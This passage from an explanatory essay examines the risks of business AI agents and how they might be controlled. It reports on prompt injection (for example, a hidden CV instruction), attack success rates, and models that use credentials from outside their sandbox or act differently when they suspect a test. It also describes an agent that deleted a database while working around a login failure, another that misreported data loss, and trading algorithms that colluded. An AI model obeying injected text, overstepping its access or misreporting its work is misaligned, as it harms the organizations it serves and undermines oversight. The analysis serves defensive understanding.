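The jobs also vary widely. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists work the model did before release, including large software migrations, the design of three working electronic devices, and a computer-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A list of permitted steps for one of these jobs would be useless for the others.

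A company can return to a short list of possible actions by narrowing the agent's job, for example to matching invoices to orders, but then it has much less reason to use an agent instead of an RPA bot. A cap on payments is a better compromise because it limits the loss while letting the agent choose its steps. Caps suit countable things, such as dollars or deleted files, but there is no obvious cap for a misleading email. That is presumably why OpenAI uses a second model to review its agents' riskier actions, although that model can make mistakes too.

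### Prompt injection

An agent reads text from strangers, and some of that text may change what it does. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes how a job applicant might use prompt injection by hiding a line in a CV that tells a recruiter's software to approve the candidate for interview.

In the older attack in the title, an attacker types a database command into a box on a web page, and a badly written site runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the site's own command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text. A language model, however, receives the developer's instructions and the stranger's text as one sequence and predicts what comes next. Developers can train it to favor their own instructions, or mark the outside text as data, but these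 measures only make an attack less likely to succeed. Blocking known phrases does little, because an attacker can keep rewording the request.

David C therefore describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy's confused compiler was easier to fix, because a customer could have given it a token for the right output file, and nothing written in that file could have changed the compiler's purpose. But the invoice agent legitimately has permission to prepare payments, and a fraudulent email can influence which ones it prepares.

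One proposed rule is that a model reading a party's text should drop to that party's privileges. At the studio, a session that reads a supplier's email could do nothing except fill in a form with the supplier's name, the amount and the order number. A second session, which never sees the email, would prepare the payment. This resembles OpenSSH's split between the process that handles connections from unknown clients and the one that holds the privileges. A false amount could still get through, as it could with a human clerk. The split also makes the agent less useful, because the second session can't use an explanation in the email that doesn't fit the form, and handling such explanations is a large part of what the agent is for.

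Measured success rates vary greatly with the setting. VentureBeat reported results for Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026, and The Decoder reported results for later models that summer.

| Model and setting | Attempts allowed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
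| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, general test by the security firm Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |
| Fable 5, same test | 15 | 2.8% |
| Mythos 5, same test | 15 | 2.6% |
| Opus 5, same test | 15 | 2.0% |

The February and summer figures come from different tests, so comparing them doesn't show how much the rate improved. Within the Gray Swan test, the rate fell by more than half from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 scenarios where it operated a web browser. That is a very good result, but a model with a true failure rate of 2.3% would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of passing 129 random scenarios without a failure.

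The number of attempts matters a great deal for an always-on agent, because attackers can send messages to its mailbox every day. Attacks on the graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the rate would have reached 78.6% after about eight attempts. Some of the attacks probably worked almost at once and others hardly ever worked.

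Suppose the 2.0% rate held outside the test, and a criminal sent 15 emails to each of 1,000 agents at different companies. On average, about 20 agents would obey. But if they all ran the same model with similar tools, wording that worked on one would probably work on many, so the actual number might be zero or several hundred.

### Brittleness as a brake

Office bots broke easily, which limited the damage they could do. The need for repairs limited how many bots there were, and each breakdown reminded people that a bot existed and gave them a reason to check what it was doing.

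Agents can get past many of the changes that stopped a bot, such as a renamed box, and they are improving quickly. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, and Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Fable 5.2 still fell short on more than half of the projects, and such failures can be harder to notice than a stopped bot because poor work can look finished.

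The deletion at PocketOS shows what can happen when an agent looks for a way around a login problem instead of stopping. An RPA bot would almost certainly have stopped, and the database would have survived. Because nobody designed that stop as a safety measure, companies are unlikely to replace it when an agent takes over a bot's job. They could add a rule, such as requiring the agent to report any failed login and wait.

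Agents' greater competence also prevents some accidents. After a screen redesign, an agent would probably find the right box by reading its label instead of typing into whatever is now in the old position.

### Access that nobody granted

In the earlier cases, software had excess permissions because people granted them and then forgot them or never examined them. Sendmail did not search the disk for passwords, but an agent can come across a key in a file, work out what it opens and try it.

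In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside its sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases.

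The drop from 39% to about 3% suggests that developers can greatly reduce this behavior, but test awareness makes it harder to know by how much. Suppose a model suspects a test in 90% of trials and breaks the rules in 1% of those, but breaks them in 10% of the trials it takes to be real. The measured rate would be 1.9%, while the rate in ordinary use could be 10%. These numbers are invented, and the real effect might be small. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the effect's size or even its direction.

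A model that thinks nothing is real may be less careful, so it is not obvious which way that belief changes its behavior. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet.

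Evidence from ordinary use is more reassuring. In its safety report on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that the model worked around permissions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. In these cases the model was trying to finish the user's task, and Anthropic found no sign of a separate goal or of long-term deception. This fits the PocketOS case. Finishing a task is a less alarming motive than a desire for power, but the car rental companies still lost their data.

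### What small rates add up to

At a rate of 0.01%, the upper limit of Anthropic's figure, an always-on agent that produces 100 completions a day would work around a permission three or four times a year. Together, 20,000 such agents would do so 73,000 times a year. Most of these workarounds would probably be trivial, but some could expose a password or change the wrong record. An agent that runs for months can also save a discovered password in its notes and keep using it.

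The 3.1% test rate can't be used in this calculation because Anthropic built those scenarios to tempt the model, and an invoice agent may run for weeks without encountering a similar one.

Even 73,000 workarounds would not amount to a plan if each served a different user's task, because the agents would have no common aim and no reason to combine the access they gained. But low average rates don't rule out agents causing trouble together. Copies of one model might all respond badly to the same rare event, and an ordinary year would give no warning of it, just as CrowdStrike's ten years of successful updates gave none. Agents can also share what they learn, as the ones that exchanged tips on DseWiki did.

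*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control over their institutions even if no agent ever broke a rule. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and customers. If AI does more of the work, that need weakens, and organizations that keep slower humans in charge fall behind their competitors. Losing control in one area then makes it harder to keep in others, for example when companies that need few workers use their wealth to influence the law. If this is right, eliminating unauthorized access would not solve the problem.

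The history of stock exchanges partly supports the argument. Within five years, the New York Stock Exchange lost most of its share of trading in the stocks it listed to faster electronic rivals, and no program had to misbehave. But people kept the power to regulate the machines and used it after 2010. Kulveit and co-authors expect that power to erode as well. The earlier cases can't test this, because no trading algorithm or office bot could do a regulator's job.

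### Trading algorithms that learn

Learning algorithms fall between a fixed script and a language-model agent. A trading algorithm of this kind can only buy or sell various amounts, but it learns its own strategy by trial and error.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market with traders who bought and sold at random, long-term investors, and a market maker who stood ready to trade with everyone. They replaced the market's speculators, who had private information about what an asset was worth, with programs that used Q-learning, a simple method of learning from rewards.

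Each program keeps a table of estimates, one for every action in every situation. After a trade, it updates the relevant entry:

**New estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × latest result**

The result includes the profit just made and the expected value of what follows. α is the weight given to each new result, so if α is 0.1, an old estimate of 10 and a result of 30 give a new estimate of 12. The program usually picks the action with the highest estimate. It sometimes tries a different one, but less often as it learns.

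If speculators compete, each trades heavily on its information and reduces the others' profits. A cartel would trade less and earn more. The trading programs were never told to form a cartel and had no way to communicate, but they often ended up with profits above the competitive level. Goldstein, one of the three researchers, explains in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for the European Central Bank, that this happened when the market had little random trading and when it had a lot, but not in between.

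With little random trading, the price reveals when a program has traded too heavily. Once the price passed a certain threshold, the other programs began trading aggressively, and profits fell for all of them. The programs learned to trade less heavily to avoid this punishment.

When there was a lot of random trading, the programs traded cautiously because they had underestimated the profit from trading heavily. Suppose heavy trading earns 12 on average and cautious trading earns 10. A few unlucky losses might push a program's estimate for heavy trading down to 8. The program then stops trading heavily, and because it experiments less and less, it may never correct the estimate. A lucky streak does less lasting harm, because the program keeps trading heavily and soon corrects its estimate. Goldstein calls the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and this second one "artificial stupidity".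 Both made the market harder to trade in and its prices less informative.

In a second paper, the three researchers gave the programs some ability to plan ahead. After a genuine rise in an asset's value, the programs acted together, again without communicating. They bought and pushed the price too high. Other traders, who follow price trends, joined in, and the programs then sold as the price came back down.

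A limit on order size would do little about this, because every order could be within the limit. Investigators who searched the firms' records would find no agreement, and Goldstein points out that regulators have traditionally required evidence of communication or intent. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it means a secret agreement, and the researchers themselves say there was none. He has a point about the word, and it could decide whether anyone has broken the law, but investors who trade with these programs would lose money whatever the behavior is called.

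The simulations are good evidence that cooperation can arise without instructions, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens in real markets. Goldstein argues that the results are quite credible because algorithms, unlike human volunteers, don't know whether they are in a laboratory. This is true of an algorithm that is just a table of numbers, but AISI's finding suggests it would not be true of a language model. The simulated market is also much simpler than a real one, where new firms can enter, rivals use different methods, and conditions may change before the programs settle on a strategy. Outsiders have no data on which firms use which algorithms, so nobody can yet check the results against actual trading.

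### What a competent agent does better

Several of the earlier failures happened while warnings went unread. Knight's staff ignored 97 emails, and Citigroup's trader clicked past a box containing 711 warnings. An agent could read all 711 in seconds, including the line at the bottom about the missing total. If it also knew that the trader meant to sell $58 million of shares, it could ask why the order listed 58 million units. A fixed program could make that comparison only if someone had thought of it beforehand.

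Agents also make some neglected reviews affordable. GSA's abandoned rule would have required 6,188 log reviews a year, or about 3,100 hours of staff time. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one). If each log were 20,000 tokens long and each report 500, a year of reviews would cost about $1,100. Someone would still have to follow up on what the agent found.

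Anthropic has done something similar on a far larger scale. After the four security incidents, it searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. Reviewing those at five minutes each would take one person more than 380 working years. Claude's review found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. However, an earlier, quicker AI search had missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth incident. People who rely on such a reviewer should test it periodically on known problems.

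Code review is another promising use. Anthropic sells a service that checks code for security flaws as programmers change it, and Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of 1,829 previously published flaws in a company test. Known flaws may be easier to find than new ones, since a model could have read about some of them in training. Still, a patient reader with access to both files could catch an error like CrowdStrike's mismatch between 20 and 21 inputs.

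An agent can also explain why it did something, while a daemon can give only the explanations its programmer wrote into its log messages. The agent's explanation helps an investigator decide where to look, but it needs checking against other records. Replit's agent, for example, wrongly told its user that his data were gone for good. An agent's judgment can also be poor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in a trial with biologists, such as citing barely relevant research.

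Most of these advantages require only permission to read and to alert someone. An agent that reviews payment logs doesn't need permission to make payments. Without that permission, an agent manipulated by a prompt injection may miss a fraud or raise a false alarm, but it can't send money. It could still leak what it reads, so the company should also restrict whom it can contact.

### Service account, employee or neither

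An organization has to manage its agents under rules written for something else. It can treat an agent as a service account, like the one that runs the nightly backup, and give it an owner, narrow permissions and expiring credentials. NIST's plan to build on existing identity standards is close to this approach. None of these controls depends on the model behaving well, but the approach assumes a predictable program. An administrator can tell that a backup account is misbehaving when it sends an email, but an invoice agent sends emails every day, so a harmful email may look normal in the log.

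Others compare an agent to an employee, as McCallum does with rogue traders. Managers give employees goals instead of scripts, start them on small tasks, and trust them with more as they prove reliable. They also divide sensitive jobs between two people. These practices suit an agent that handles exceptions and asks questions. But an agent has nothing at stake comparable to an employee's salary or reputation. Getting to know one employee also teaches a manager nothing about a thousand others, whereas a thousand agents may share one model and all its faults.

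The evidence best supports the view that an agent is neither a service account nor an employee. The service-account model is right for permissions, because a bank can enforce a cap without trusting anybody's judgment. The employee model is more useful for deciding which tasks to delegate and how to review the results. Neither model prepares an organization for an agent that may follow instructions written in an incoming invoice.

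The difference matters when a company has one agent check another's work. A second clerk may well catch a fraudulent invoice that the first missed, but two copies of the same model may both accept it, just as a backup server running Falcon could crash along with the main one. The studio would be safer if Nadia did the second check, or even if a simple script compared each invoice with the original order.
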